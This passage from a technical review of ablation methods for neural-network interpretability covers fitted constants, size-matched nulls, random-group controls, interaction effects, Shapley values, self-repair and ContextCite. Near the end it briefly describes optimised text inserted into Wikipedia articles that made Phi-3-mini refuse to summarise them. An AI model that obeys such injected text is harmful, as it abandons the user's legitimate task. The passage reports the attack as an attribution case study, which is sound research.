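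They also kept 1,000 of the model's 32,491 internal connections and ablated the rest. The loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. A small part of the model could therefore account for much more of the behaviour than it had appeared to under earlier methods.

These percentages come from internal components of one small model and may differ considerably for input embeddings. Later work has used the method, but it has not become standard. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model behind a behaviour, includes optimal constants as an option, but its main score uses matched inputs, according to *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). Li and Subramani's 2026 comparison of circuits used zeros and means. Miller and colleagues found that small changes in the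 ablation method considerably changed the scores for the same circuit, and concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

### Could a fitted constant hide a real dependence?

The main objection to the optimal constant is that it may understate a group's importance, because the experimenter has searched for the value that minimises the loss. This objection is especially strong for input embeddings, because engineers can train input vectors to make a fixed language model perform a task, a technique called prompt tuning. The optimal constant might similarly make the model continue a behaviour that the removed text had caused.

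For example, suppose a model always follows hints, and 80% of the hints in the reference set read "B". A fitted vector that means "answer B" would preserve 80% of the answers, so the measured effect would be 20 percentage points. If the hints were split equally among A, B, C and D, a vector like this would preserve only 25% of the answers, and the measured effect would rise to 75 points. Balancing the reference set therefore removes much of the problem.

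Li and Janson reply that a constant adds no new computation to the network. They tested this by keeping random sets of connections and fitting constants for everything else. If constants could create the behaviour by themselves, random sets should have worked nearly as well as chosen ones. On the prompts about a gift, the average loss was 2.72 for random sets and 0.18 for a chosen one, which is good evidence against the objection in that setting. The evidence is weaker for input groups, because ablating one passage leaves the whole network intact, with many more mechanisms that a fitted vector could trigger. Li and Janson concede that optimal constants may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task.

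A constant is still much less flexible than a correction to the outputs. In the earlier tumour example, where the score was 3A − B, a linear correction hid most of the effect of removing A by reversing the sign of B. A constant in place of A can't do that. At best it outweighs B, so the classifier gives the same answer every time and agreement is 50%. This removes B's misleading signal without making the classifier use B as a replacement for A.

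The loss used to fit the constant also matters. A constant fitted to the correct answers can make the network better at the task than it was before the ablation, so the measured effect can be negative. *MIB* allows this because it fits its constants to a language-modelling loss on the task data. Li and Janson's loss is lowest when the ablated network matches the original, so it doesn't reward improvement. But the fitted constant is guaranteed to do the least damage only as measured by the loss used for fitting, so the constant with the lowest KL divergence might not give the highest agreement.

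Using a separate constant for each of 100 token positions, with 4,096 coordinates each, requires fitting 409,600 numbers. These could overfit a small set of prompts, so the experimenter should measure the effect on prompts not used for fitting. Using one vector for all positions reduces the risk. *MIB* starts from the mean, allows up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent and stops early if the loss on separate validation data stops improving.

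The best constant for one group can also change when the experimenter ablates another group with it. Arora and colleagues note that a complete account of n components requires 2ⁿ runs, one for each combination. Five input groups give 31 combinations that ablate at least one group, and each may need its own fitted constants.

The fitted effect is best treated as an estimate of the least damage that losing the group can do. If it is large, and fitting from several starting points gives similar results, the apparent dependence on the group is unlikely to be due to a badly chosen constant. If it is small, the network can produce the behaviour without the group's information, but it may need that particular constant to do so.

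### Training with groups masked at random

Another approach is to train the network on inputs with missing tokens. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every input to each training batch, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six data sets, while accuracy on inputs with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points. The choice of substitute then made almost no difference, although attention masking was still 2.2 points better than the zero vector with 80% of the tokens removed.

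They argue for this training because people expect an explanation to reflect what a network learned from data, whereas its response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting weights. This differs from the usual concern about separating lost information from disturbance, since they consider it clear that the replacement caused any drop in a trained network's confidence. Suppose a network has learned to classify single words as positive or negative, and an experimenter explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the network's prediction for the mask token, which its sentiment training never covered. The weight w in the two-sensor example is arbitrary in the same way.

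There is good reason to train a network with gaps in its input, but the ablation results then describe the newly trained network rather than the original. Li and Janson point out that hiding parts at random rewards a network for spreading the same computation over many components, so a network trained this way may actually depend less on any one group of embeddings than the original did.

Experiments by Hase and colleagues are consistent with this concern. They used random search to look for the words whose removal most reduced a network's confidence in its answer. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the largest drops they found averaged 56 percentage points for ordinary networks and 32 for networks trained on text with gaps. They attribute such differences to the ordinary networks' erratic responses to unfamiliar inputs. But the networks trained with gaps may also have learned to find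 the answer in more than one place, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the two-sensor example, a network trained with gaps would learn to use B whenever A is missing. Ablating A would then have no effect, as with conditional imputation, even if the original network used only A. The method therefore suits developers who can choose how to train a robot or classifier and want it to cope with missing inputs, but it is much less suitable for finding out what an existing network depends on.

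A gap may not be neutral even when the network was trained with random gaps. In Kamalov's dementia networks, which were trained this way, missing data still received some of the attribution for predictions.

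## How can lost information be told apart from mere disturbance?

One way to separate deletion from spoofing is to measure the disturbance on its own. The experimenter makes a second, equally large alteration that leaves the information in place, or that removes something the behaviour shouldn't depend on, and compares the damage from the two alterations.

### A disturbance of the same size

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) develops such a comparison for the internal blocks of image classifiers. Replacing a vector x with a substitute r is the same as adding the difference Δ = r − x. The paper's control, the size-matched null, instead adds a scrambled version of Δ at the same place.

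The shuffled null puts the coordinates of Δ in a random order, while the sign-flip null keeps their order and reverses the signs of about half of them at random. If Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), a shuffled version might be (0, 2, 3, −1) and a sign-flipped version (3, 1, 0, −2). All three have length √14, so they move x equally far, but only the real Δ turns x into r. Under either null, x is still present, with an unrelated vector added to it.

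The content effect is the difference in damage:

content effect = E[m(x + scrambled Δ)] − E[m(x + Δ)]

If it is positive, the real ablation does more harm than an equally large disturbance.

In the earlier gripper example, the gripper closes when A + B − 5 is above 0, where A is 4 or 6 and B is −2 or +2. Zeroing A is the same as adding −A. The sign-flipped null adds +A, which doubles A to 8 or 12, so the gripper always closes. Zeroing A and its null both give 50% agreement with the original behaviour, so the content effect of A is 0. Zeroing B also gives 50% agreement, but its null doubles B to −4 or +4, which changes no decision and gives 100% agreement. The content effect of B is therefore 50 points. Comparing with the null correctly identifies B as the input that drives the gripper, which zeroing alone could not do because it gives 50% agreement for both inputs.

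A content effect of 0 is weaker evidence when both alterations reduce agreement to chance. Suppose the gripper instead closes whenever A is above 5 and otherwise stays open. Zeroing A keeps the gripper open and doubling A keeps it closed, so agreement is again 50% in both cases and the content effect is 0, even though A alone determines the gripper's behaviour. Mean substitution avoids the problem here. Setting A to its mean of 5 keeps the gripper open, for 50% agreement, while the sign-flipped null turns 4 into 3 and 6 into 7, which leaves agreement at 100%. The content effect is then 50 points. It is therefore better to build the null from mean substitution, as Kousar and Zia did, particularly when a group has a large constant part.

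### What the null found in image classifiers

MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba layers. Kousar and Zia replaced the output of one block at a time with its mean over 256 reference images, and tested every alteration on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They averaged the shuffled null over ten random orders, using the same ten orders for every image. They ran the same test on DeiT-Small and Swin-T, which have no Mamba layers.

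In MambaVision-T, the smallest of three versions, ablating the block that looked most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, while the block's shuffled nulls lowered it by 1.29 points on average. An unrelated disturbance at that position therefore does at least as much harm as the ablation, though an experimenter with only the first figure would probably have concluded that the block computes something vital.

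Averaged over the twelve blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Kousar and Zia had decided to treat anything within 0.10 points of zero as equivalent to zero, and the whole interval lies within that range. The test can detect content effects, since it found them in the other two networks, where real ablations were worse than their nulls by up to 4.2 points for a single block in DeiT-Small and 1.0 point in Swin-T.

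| Network | Average damage from ablating one block | Real ablation worse by up to | Null worse by up to | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 points | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 points | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 points | 4.22 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

The first column explains an important caveat. Ablating one of MambaVision's blocks does little damage to begin with, and a block that costs 0.1 points can't have a content effect of 1 point. Kousar and Zia therefore also compute a content share, which is the typical size of the content effects divided by the typical size of the damage, with a correction for sampling noise. By this measure MambaVision-T is about the same as Swin-T. The result is good evidence that the network tolerates the loss of any one block, but it doesn't show that its blocks carry unusually little content. (Ablating all blocks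 of one type together did far more damage than matching nulls.)

Averaging over blocks can also hide effects, because positive and negative ones cancel. Swin-T's average content effect was only 0.07 points, although eight of its twelve blocks had clear effects.

The effect is negative when the null does more damage than the real ablation, as in DeiT-Small's first layer, where the shuffled null caused a 10.1-point drop and the real ablation a 1.4-point drop. Shuffling can move a large value into a coordinate that is normally tiny, which may give later layers a very unfamiliar input. The sign-flip null avoids this by keeping each coordinate at its usual size, and in MambaVision-T it gave nearly the same results as shuffling. It is a milder control, though, since about half of its coordinates are identical to those of the real ablation.

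### Using the null on input groups

These experiments were on internal blocks, so using the null on input embeddings is an adaptation. The main difference is that overwriting an input embedding replaces the whole starting vector, whereas a block adds its output to a running vector. The largest block ablation in MambaVision-T changed that running vector by about 30% of its length. The normalisation that follows an overwritten embedding can also undo the matching.

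If embeddings have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.1, as in the earlier calculations, mean substitution leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is about 0.32. The shuffled null adds a nearly perpendicular vector with a squared length of about 0.9, so the cosine is 1/√1.9, or about 0.73. After normalisation, the null is therefore a much smaller disturbance than the ablation, and some of the apparent content effect would be due to that difference. The experimenter would have to make the scrambled Δ about 3.2 times as long to equalise the two. Even then, as with Gaussian noise, the original token would still be recoverable in principle.

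Even when the ablation and the null change the embeddings by the same amount, comparing them doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of losing information. Kousar and Zia define the content effect as the damage that depends on the direction of the change, but a network may be more sensitive to some directions for reasons unrelated to the information they carry. A shuffled word embedding also resembles no real word, so the null may do extra damage and make the content effect look too small.

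The reference set also has to suit the test inputs. When Kousar and Zia enlarged the images from 224 to 384 pixels, the average content effect was +0.23 points with means from the larger images, but −0.005 with means reused from the smaller ones. A mean from the wrong kind of input adds the same irrelevant shift to the ablation and its null, which can hide the difference between them. The same could happen if a robot were tested in one room using means recorded in another.

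### Random groups of equal size

Another control ablates randomly chosen groups. Yan and colleagues' OmniTrace results already subtract the increase in loss from hiding an equal number of random parts, and they call the remainder the lift. In documents split into fifteen passages and images, hiding the top two raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's loss by 0.42 nats per token, and hiding two random ones raised it by 0.08. In audio, hiding the top 20% of a clip raised the loss by 0.14 nats, and hiding a random 20% raised it by 0.08. Reporting only the 0.14 would have greatly overstated the importance of the selected seconds. However, random seconds of a clip also contain some relevant sound, so subtracting their effect removes some real dependence along with the disturbance.

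Two ablations that hide the same number of parts may not hide the same amount of input. An image in these documents takes up hundreds of tokens and a passage only a few dozen, and OmniTrace's top choice was nearly twice as long as the average part. This could inflate the lift, although the measured effect of hiding a part had almost no correlation with its length (0.09). When size is a concern, the experimenter can match it directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which ablates internal features of a language model, adds random features to the control until the control removes about as much activity as the real ablation.

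Comparing against only a few random groups can also mislead, because one of them may contain something vital. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that removing selected layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B did less damage on average than removing the same number of random layers. The results varied widely because some of the random sets of six included critical early layers. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found a similarly long tail of damage among random sets of neurons. It therefore helps to report how many random groups did as much damage as the group being tested, as well as their average.

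This control needs many comparable groups, such as the fifteen passages in a long prompt. A robot with one wrist camera lacks such groups, and a random selection of its image patches would not be a fair comparison with the whole image, so a size-matched null is more practical.

### Groups and behaviours that should be unaffected

An experimenter can also ablate a group that should not matter. In a prompt, this could be an added passage on an unrelated subject, of the same length as the passage under study. If overwriting the unrelated passage does just as much damage, the damage probably comes from the replacement rather than from lost information. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar control for a model with 16 extra vectors in its input. In a version whose training did not specifically encourage these vectors to carry visual information, removing them left accuracy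 unchanged at 79.51%. The removal itself was therefore harmless in that version, but this is only indirect evidence about the main model, which was trained differently.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) creates a baseline for the internal connections of language models. It adds random paths to the part of the network under study, assumes they are unnecessary, and measures the effect of removing their connections.

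The simplest check is to replace a group with its own original value. This should change nothing, so any change means the code has a bug. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) pairs each real intervention with four of these checks and 32 random changes of equal size.

A group can pass all these controls and still not be specific to the behaviour. Ablating Li and Subramani's task circuits usually did more damage than ablating equally large random parts of the model. But with one selection method, ablating a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. Li and Subramani conclude that these circuits consist largely of parts the model needs for almost everything.

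The equivalent for inputs is to measure a behaviour that should survive the ablation. If overwriting a hint changes the answer to one question only because the hint's information is lost, the answers to other questions in the same prompt should stay the same. Yan and colleagues applied this idea within a single response by hiding the input parts that seemed to support one sentence, then comparing the loss on that sentence with the loss on the others. On audio, hiding the parts that OmniTrace selected raised the loss on the target sentence by 0.084 nats more than on the other sentences. For parts selected only because their content resembled the target sentence, the difference was 0.005 nats, so those parts had almost no specific connection with it.

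### Comparing several substitutes

Trying several substitutes can expose damage that only one of them causes. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested models that reason about pictures with latent tokens, which are vectors that a model generates and feeds back into its own input in place of words. The table shows the accuracy of one such model, Monet, at two stages of its training.

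| Latent tokens replaced with | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the model's own tokens) | 76% | 83% |
| Zeros | 41% | 85% |
| Random noise | 71% | 82% |
| Tokens from an unrelated image | 75% | 81% |
| A gap (tokens skipped) | 78% | 83% |

The earlier version does just as well when it skips its latent tokens, so the 35-point drop when they are replaced with zeros must come from the zeros. An experimenter who tried only zeros would wrongly conclude that the model relies heavily on the tokens. Viveiros and colleagues point out that if accuracy holds up with even one uninformative substitute, the model doesn't need the tokens to achieve it. One harmful substitute doesn't show that the model needs them, because it may only be disruptive.

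They also showed that their substitutes could reveal a real dependence. They trained a model on puzzles about rotated shapes, in which the correct latent tokens gave it information it could not easily get from the picture. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The model scored 86% with the correct tokens and between 25% and 30% with the uninformative substitutes.

The result was different for RoT, a model that solves mathematics problems with similar vectors. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, found that deleting the vectors, or replacing them with random ones of the same length, cut accuracy from 43% to 1%. Accuracy stayed at 42% with vectors from a different problem, and at 43% with a constant. RoT clearly needs vectors of a familiar kind in those positions, but the information they carry about the particular problem hardly matters. Noise had done little harm to Monet, but for RoT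 a test with noise alone would have wrongly suggested that this information was essential.

If an experimenter tries many substitutes on a small test set, chance will tend to make the best one look better than it is, even if they all have the same true effect. It is safer to choose the substitute using half of the inputs and measure its effect on the other half.

### Why behaviour measures disagree

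A size-matched null doesn't make up for a poor behaviour measure. In the gripper example, zeroing B and applying its null both leave the rate of closing at 50%. B's content effect is 0 measured by that rate, because opposite errors cancel, but 50 points measured by agreement.

Log-probability is more sensitive than either, but it depends on both which answer the network chooses and how confident it is. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on each of four images, and gives every other class a lower probability. After an ablation, the correct class has 0.9 on three images but 0.4 on the fourth, where a wrong class has 0.6. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, even though the average log-probability of the correct class rises by 0.39 nats.

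Something similar happened in MambaVision-T. Ablating its last attention block lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, while the null lowered it by only 0.04. Yet the ablation raised the average probability of the correct class, and the null did more harm as measured by log-probability. Kousar and Zia attribute such reversals to the network's unusually low confidence, which averaged 0.61 although 82% of its answers were correct. A change that makes such a network more confident can raise the log-probability of the correct class even while causing errors.

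To separate the two, they also recorded the rank of the correct class among all 1,000. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes the network's confidence but not the ranks. The ablations and their nulls damaged rank nearly equally, so the differences in log-probability were mostly shifts in confidence. Rank is less useful when there are only two or three possible answers, because it then adds little to accuracy.

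The choice of which answer to track also matters. Accuracy and the rank of the correct class measure performance, whereas agreement with the network's original answer measures whether its behaviour has changed. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) tracks the probability and rank of the model's own final answer, whether or not it is correct. This is more suitable for explaining a behaviour, because the model's mistakes also need explaining.

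The experimenter should choose the main measure in advance and report the others as well. If ablating a group changes log-probability but not rank or agreement, the group affects the network's confidence more than its behaviour.

### Intervals, equivalence and repeated tests

Each input goes through the original network, the ablation and the null, so the analysis should keep that input's three results together. A paired bootstrap does this by drawing inputs at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then recomputing the content effect. Kousar and Zia repeated this 2,000 times and took the range of the middle 95% of the recomputed effects.

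Pairing can narrow the interval considerably. Suppose that on 1,000 inputs agreement is 80% after the ablation and 84% after the null, a content effect of 4 points. If we treated these as separate samples, the 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 7.4 points. But if the null alone agrees with the original on 50 inputs, the ablation alone on 10, and the two match on the rest, the paired interval runs from about 2.5 to 5.5 points.

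The draws should be independent. Yan and colleagues resampled whole questions for their response-level results, but individual sentences for their sentence-level results. Sentences from the same response are likely to be similar, so the sentence-level intervals may be too narrow.

The null also varies between random draws. With a single shuffled order, the first block of Swin-T seemed to have a content effect of 1.65 points, but with ten orders the estimate was 0.32 points. More test images would not have corrected this error, because it came from the choice of order.

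A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that an effect is zero, since the experiment may have been too small to detect it. To claim practically no effect, the experimenter sets a margin in advance and checks that the whole 90% interval lies inside it. Kousar and Zia chose a margin of 0.10 points after a pilot with one shuffled order but before the main runs. They justified it by the null's standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08 points per block. The margin is still wide for some blocks, including one whose ablation had a total effect of only 0.08 points.

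Few experiments could meet a margin that small. If a robot attempts 200 tasks and the ablation and null lead to different outcomes in 10% of them, a 90% interval extends almost 4 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The smallest margin worth setting would then be about 5 points, and even then the result would pass only if the estimate was very close to zero.

With a very large test set, even tiny effects can be statistically significant. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019) notes that any change to a feature will alter a model's output numerically, so the hypothesis of no change is always false. It instead tests whether the output differs from what uninformative values of the feature would produce. In MambaVision-T, almost every block had a statistically significant content effect in log-probability, but none was much larger than 0.1 nats. The size of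 an effect and its interval are therefore more useful than a p-value alone.

Testing many groups produces false positives, so the threshold has to be stricter. The Holm correction compares the smallest of n p-values with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on until one fails. The number of tests therefore affects how many random groups a control needs. If the real group does more damage than all N random ones, its p-value can be no smaller than 1/(N + 1). With 20 random groups that is 0.048, which is above the first threshold of 0.025 for even two tests. *Calibrated concept profiles* used 320 random sets for 16 concepts, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/321, just under the first threshold of 0.05/16.

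When groups contain smaller groups, the experimenter can test them in stages. *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution* (2018) tests a large group first and its parts only if the whole has a significant effect. This helps when there are many candidates, such as the 8,740 in the paper's study of asthma attacks. But if one part of a group improves performance and another worsens it by the same amount, the whole group shows no effect and the procedure never tests the parts.

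## What follows when removing one group changes nothing?

If ablating a group leaves a network's behaviour unchanged on every test input, the simplest explanation is that the network doesn't use the group. But another group may carry the same information, later layers may make up for the loss, or the experimenter may have divided the input so finely that no single group matters much. One ablation can't distinguish these explanations because it leaves everything else in place.

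### Either input is enough, or both are needed

Suppose a network outputs max(a, b), where the inputs a and b both equal 1, and removing an input means replacing it with 0. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Two passages that state the same answer work this way.

If the output is a × b and both inputs are 1, removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. The two effects add up to 2, although the output was only 1. This happens when one passage names a person's employer, another gives the employer's address, and the question asks where the person works.

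The interaction term measures how far the two inputs are from acting independently:

interaction = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

Let a and b each be 1 when the corresponding group of embeddings is present and 0 when it is removed. The interaction between the groups is the output with both present, minus the output with only the first, minus the output with only the second, plus the output with neither. It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for max(a, b), 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for a × b, and 0 for a + b.

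Shapley values, which Kamalov used to divide credit among types of medical data, avoid both the missing credit and the double counting. The experimenter starts with every group ablated, restores the groups one at a time, and records how much each restoration changes the output. A group's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With max(a, b), the input restored first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing. With a × b, the input restored last gets all the credit. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so its value is 1/2 under both functions.

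| | max(a, b) | a × b |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one input | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only one input left | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

The Shapley values always add up to the effect of removing all the groups, but they can't show whether removing one group would change the network's behaviour. That depends on the interaction between groups, which has opposite signs in the two examples.

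For n groups, the formula is

Shapley value of group i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other groups, |S| is the number of groups in S, and v(S) is the behaviour measure when only the groups in S keep their original values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the groups in S return before i.

Each extra group doubles the number of runs per input, from 1,024 for ten groups to 32,768 for fifteen. With more than about ten groups, sampling random orders is usually more practical. All orders share the intact input and the fully ablated one, so each order of fifteen groups needs 14 new runs, and 200 orders need 2,800. In the max example, 200 random orders would estimate each value of 1/2 with a standard error of about 0.035.

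A small Shapley value can still be misleading. If ten passages state the answer and any one is enough, each gets a value of only 1/10. A passage with a weak influence of its own could get the same value.

### Removing a group or keeping only that group

Removing a group tests whether it is necessary, and keeping only that group tests whether it is sufficient. Each input is sufficient but not necessary for max(a, b), and necessary but not sufficient for a × b.

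With two groups, the two tests together provide everything in the table. A group's Shapley value is the average of its removal effect and the gain from restoring only that group to a fully ablated input. The interaction between the two groups is the removal effect minus that gain.

The same method works with many groups if the experimenter treats the rest of the input as a single second group. Suppose a model gives its original answer to 90% of questions with the whole document, 90% without passage A, 85% with only passage A, and 30% with no passages. Removing A has no effect, but keeping only A gains 55 percentage points over having no passages, so other passages must duplicate what A provides. A score of 30% with only A would have made it much more likely that the model doesn't use A. Testing all n groups this way takes 2n + 2 runs per input, or 32 for fifteen passages.

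The question and instructions need to stay in place throughout, or the test would measure whether the model can guess what it was asked. In OmniTrace, Yan and colleagues never hide the question, the answer options or the system prompt. They also ran a keep-only test, in which they hid everything except the parts of the input their method ranked highest. The results agreed with their removal tests, though not reliably for every amount of video. However, keeping only one group means overwriting nearly all of the rest, which is a much larger disturbance than removing one group.

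The two tests can also both miss a group that the network uses. Suppose passage A states the answer in full, while passages B1 and B2 each contain half of it:

output = max(a, b1 × b2)

Removing B1 changes nothing because A remains, and keeping only B1 gains nothing because B2 is missing. But if A were absent, the answer would depend entirely on B1 and B2. The Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B1 and B2.

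### Removing several groups together

The most direct way to test whether groups duplicate each other is to remove them together. The best evidence of how much single ablations can miss comes from internal blocks. When Kousar and Zia ablated each of MambaVision-T's six attention blocks separately, accuracy fell by 0.23 to 1.13 percentage points per block, or 2.96 points in total. Ablating all six together lowered accuracy by 20.58 points, about seven times as much. For the six Mamba blocks, the separate losses added up to 1.06 points and the joint loss was 3.90. Across the three sizes of MambaVision, the joint loss was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate losses.

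A network might tolerate one small disturbance but not six at once, so a joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses doesn't prove that the blocks duplicate one another. Kousar and Zia checked this with size-matched nulls, which disturb the same blocks by the same amount. Applying the nulls to all six attention blocks at once caused a loss of 7.81 points, 2.5 times the sum of the losses from applying them separately. Some of the compounding therefore comes from disturbance alone, but the other 12.77 points of the joint ablation loss depend on what the ablation removed.

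Testing pairs would have revealed little of this duplication. Only 9 of the 66 pairs of blocks had a statistically significant interaction. The researchers ran nulls for the four strongest pairs, and in three the nulls reproduced nearly all of the interaction. The duplication is apparently spread over larger sets of blocks. The same can happen with passages, because if three state the answer, removing any two still leaves one.

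Two groups can also appear to interact because of how behaviour is measured. Suppose a model answers B when a score is above 0. Two passages each add 2 to the score, and the rest of the input contributes −1, so the total is 3. Removing one passage leaves 1, and removing both leaves −1. The passages look like duplicates because the answer changes only when both are gone, but their effects on the score are additive, and they may contain different evidence for the same answer. Measuring the score, or the log-odds of the answer, as well as agreement can reveal this.

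Fifteen passages form 105 pairs and 455 sets of three, so testing every set is rarely practical. Starting with likely duplicates, such as all the passages that mention the answer, is usually better. Another approach is to remove one passage, then measure the effect of also removing each of the others in turn. If removing a passage now has a much larger effect than removing it alone, it was probably a backup for the first.

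### When later layers make up for the loss

An important part of a network can also seem unimportant because later layers compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study of this, examined a 7-billion-parameter language model. The researchers gave it 1,209 prompts that ended just before a fact, such as the sport that the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts.

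In McGrath and colleagues' examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the ablation than it had in the intact network. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Dropout could not explain the recovery, because they had trained this model without it.

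A layer's direct effect is the change its removal causes when every later component is held at its original value, while its total effect also includes how later components change in response. If a layer directly adds 1.0 to an answer's score and later layers restore 0.7 after its removal, the total effect is only 0.3. Ablating an input group measures a total effect, since every layer can change in response.

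Later studies disagree about what causes the repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of it to the final normalisation. In Pythia-160M, the researchers ablated a head in the last attention layer, where no later component could compensate, and still found some repair. Suppose the removed head supplied 1 of the 11 units in an answer's score, and the final vector is 5% shorter without it. Normalisation then enlarges the remaining 10 units to about 10.5, so the score falls by about half a unit instead of a full unit.

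*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied backup attention heads in GPT-2-small, using the prompts about two people and a gift. Removing the three heads that mainly supply the correct name reduced that name's lead over the other only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

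They also prove that, in the intact network, a fully dormant backup can have the same activity, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, and rank heads by how much that effect grows. This ranked a known backup above another head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed three other heads that caused similar damage, the probability fell to 0.40, so the ranking doesn't merely reflect how badly the network was disturbed.

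*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the network doesn't switch anything on when a group is removed. Suppose a later unit always subtracts half of an earlier signal of 1. The signal's net contribution is 0.5, so removing it lowers the output by 0.5. An experimenter who expected a drop of 1 would conclude that the network had repaired half the damage, although the later unit followed the same rule throughout.

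To test this, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. They then changed these neurons' signal in steps from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer. Of 81 later units, 52 opposed the signal in the way the theory predicts, and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the units' contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well.

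This is good evidence that some apparent repair is just the release of a steady opposing force. It doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere, because the researchers chose units that write words for truth or falsehood. In GPT-2-small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

The dispute makes little practical difference to someone ablating input groups. Under either explanation, the ablation correctly measures how the network behaves without the group, but may understate how much the group contributed when it was present.

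Knowledge from training can have a similar effect. If a passage states that Paris is the capital of France, a language model asked for the capital will probably still answer "Paris" when the passage is removed. The duplicate information is in the weights, so there is no second input group to remove. Changing the passage is more informative than removing it. If the model answers "Lyon" when the passage names Lyon, its answer depends on the passage, even though it didn't need the passage to answer "Paris".

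### Hiding random parts of a prompt

Testing a random sample of combinations and fitting a simple model to the results takes less compute than testing every combination. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) do this in *ContextCite*, a method for finding which sentences in a prompt led a language model to make a particular statement.

They split the supplied text into sentences and generate random subsets, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. For each subset, they delete the other sentences from the raw text and calculate the probability p that the model would make its original statement. They then fit

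log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ w₀ + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

Here v is 1 if a sentence remains and 0 if it was deleted, and the weight w is that sentence's score. The weights are fitted with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many of them to exactly zero.

This works with few runs because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 subsets were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Deleting each sentence separately would have taken 98 runs. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of deleting both was nearly the sum of the effects of deleting each alone.

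The fit is misleading when sentences interact. Fitting max(a, b) by ordinary least squares gives both sentences a weight of 1/2, and so does fitting a × b. The method therefore gives the same scores whether either sentence is enough or both are necessary. For max(a, b), it predicts that deleting one sentence will lower the output by 1/2, when the true effect is 0.

A common test of the fit may not reveal this problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues correlate the ranks of the predicted and actual results over random subsets and report high values. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) likewise reports that linear models can predict the effects of ablation faithfully. But for max(a, b), the linear model predicts 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25 for the four subsets, while the true values are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The rank correlation is 0.82, although every prediction is wrong. A better check is to compare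 the predicted and actual values for the specific deletions of interest.

Many duplicates are even harder to detect. If any one of ten sentences is enough, a random subset that keeps each sentence with a probability of 50% nearly always contains at least one of them. Each sentence has a weight of only 1/512, which Lasso would probably set to zero. Deleting one sentence at a time would miss them too. Lowering the probability to 10% would raise the weight to about 0.39, but it would leave the model with very little text.

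Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a case of duplication. They optimised text to make the model Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise Wikipedia articles, then inserted it into the articles. In an article about Tupper Lake in New York, ContextCite gave the highest score to an original sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the inserted attack. The model refused to discuss that subject even without the attack, so deleting only the attack would not have stopped the refusal. An auditor who expected a single cause could have drawn the wrong conclusion from either test.

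One remedy is to add a product term, such as w_ab × v_a × v_b, for each pair that might interact. The term's weight equals the interaction, which is −1 or +1 in the two examples above. Adding a term for every pair would require many more runs, so choosing the pairs in advance is better.

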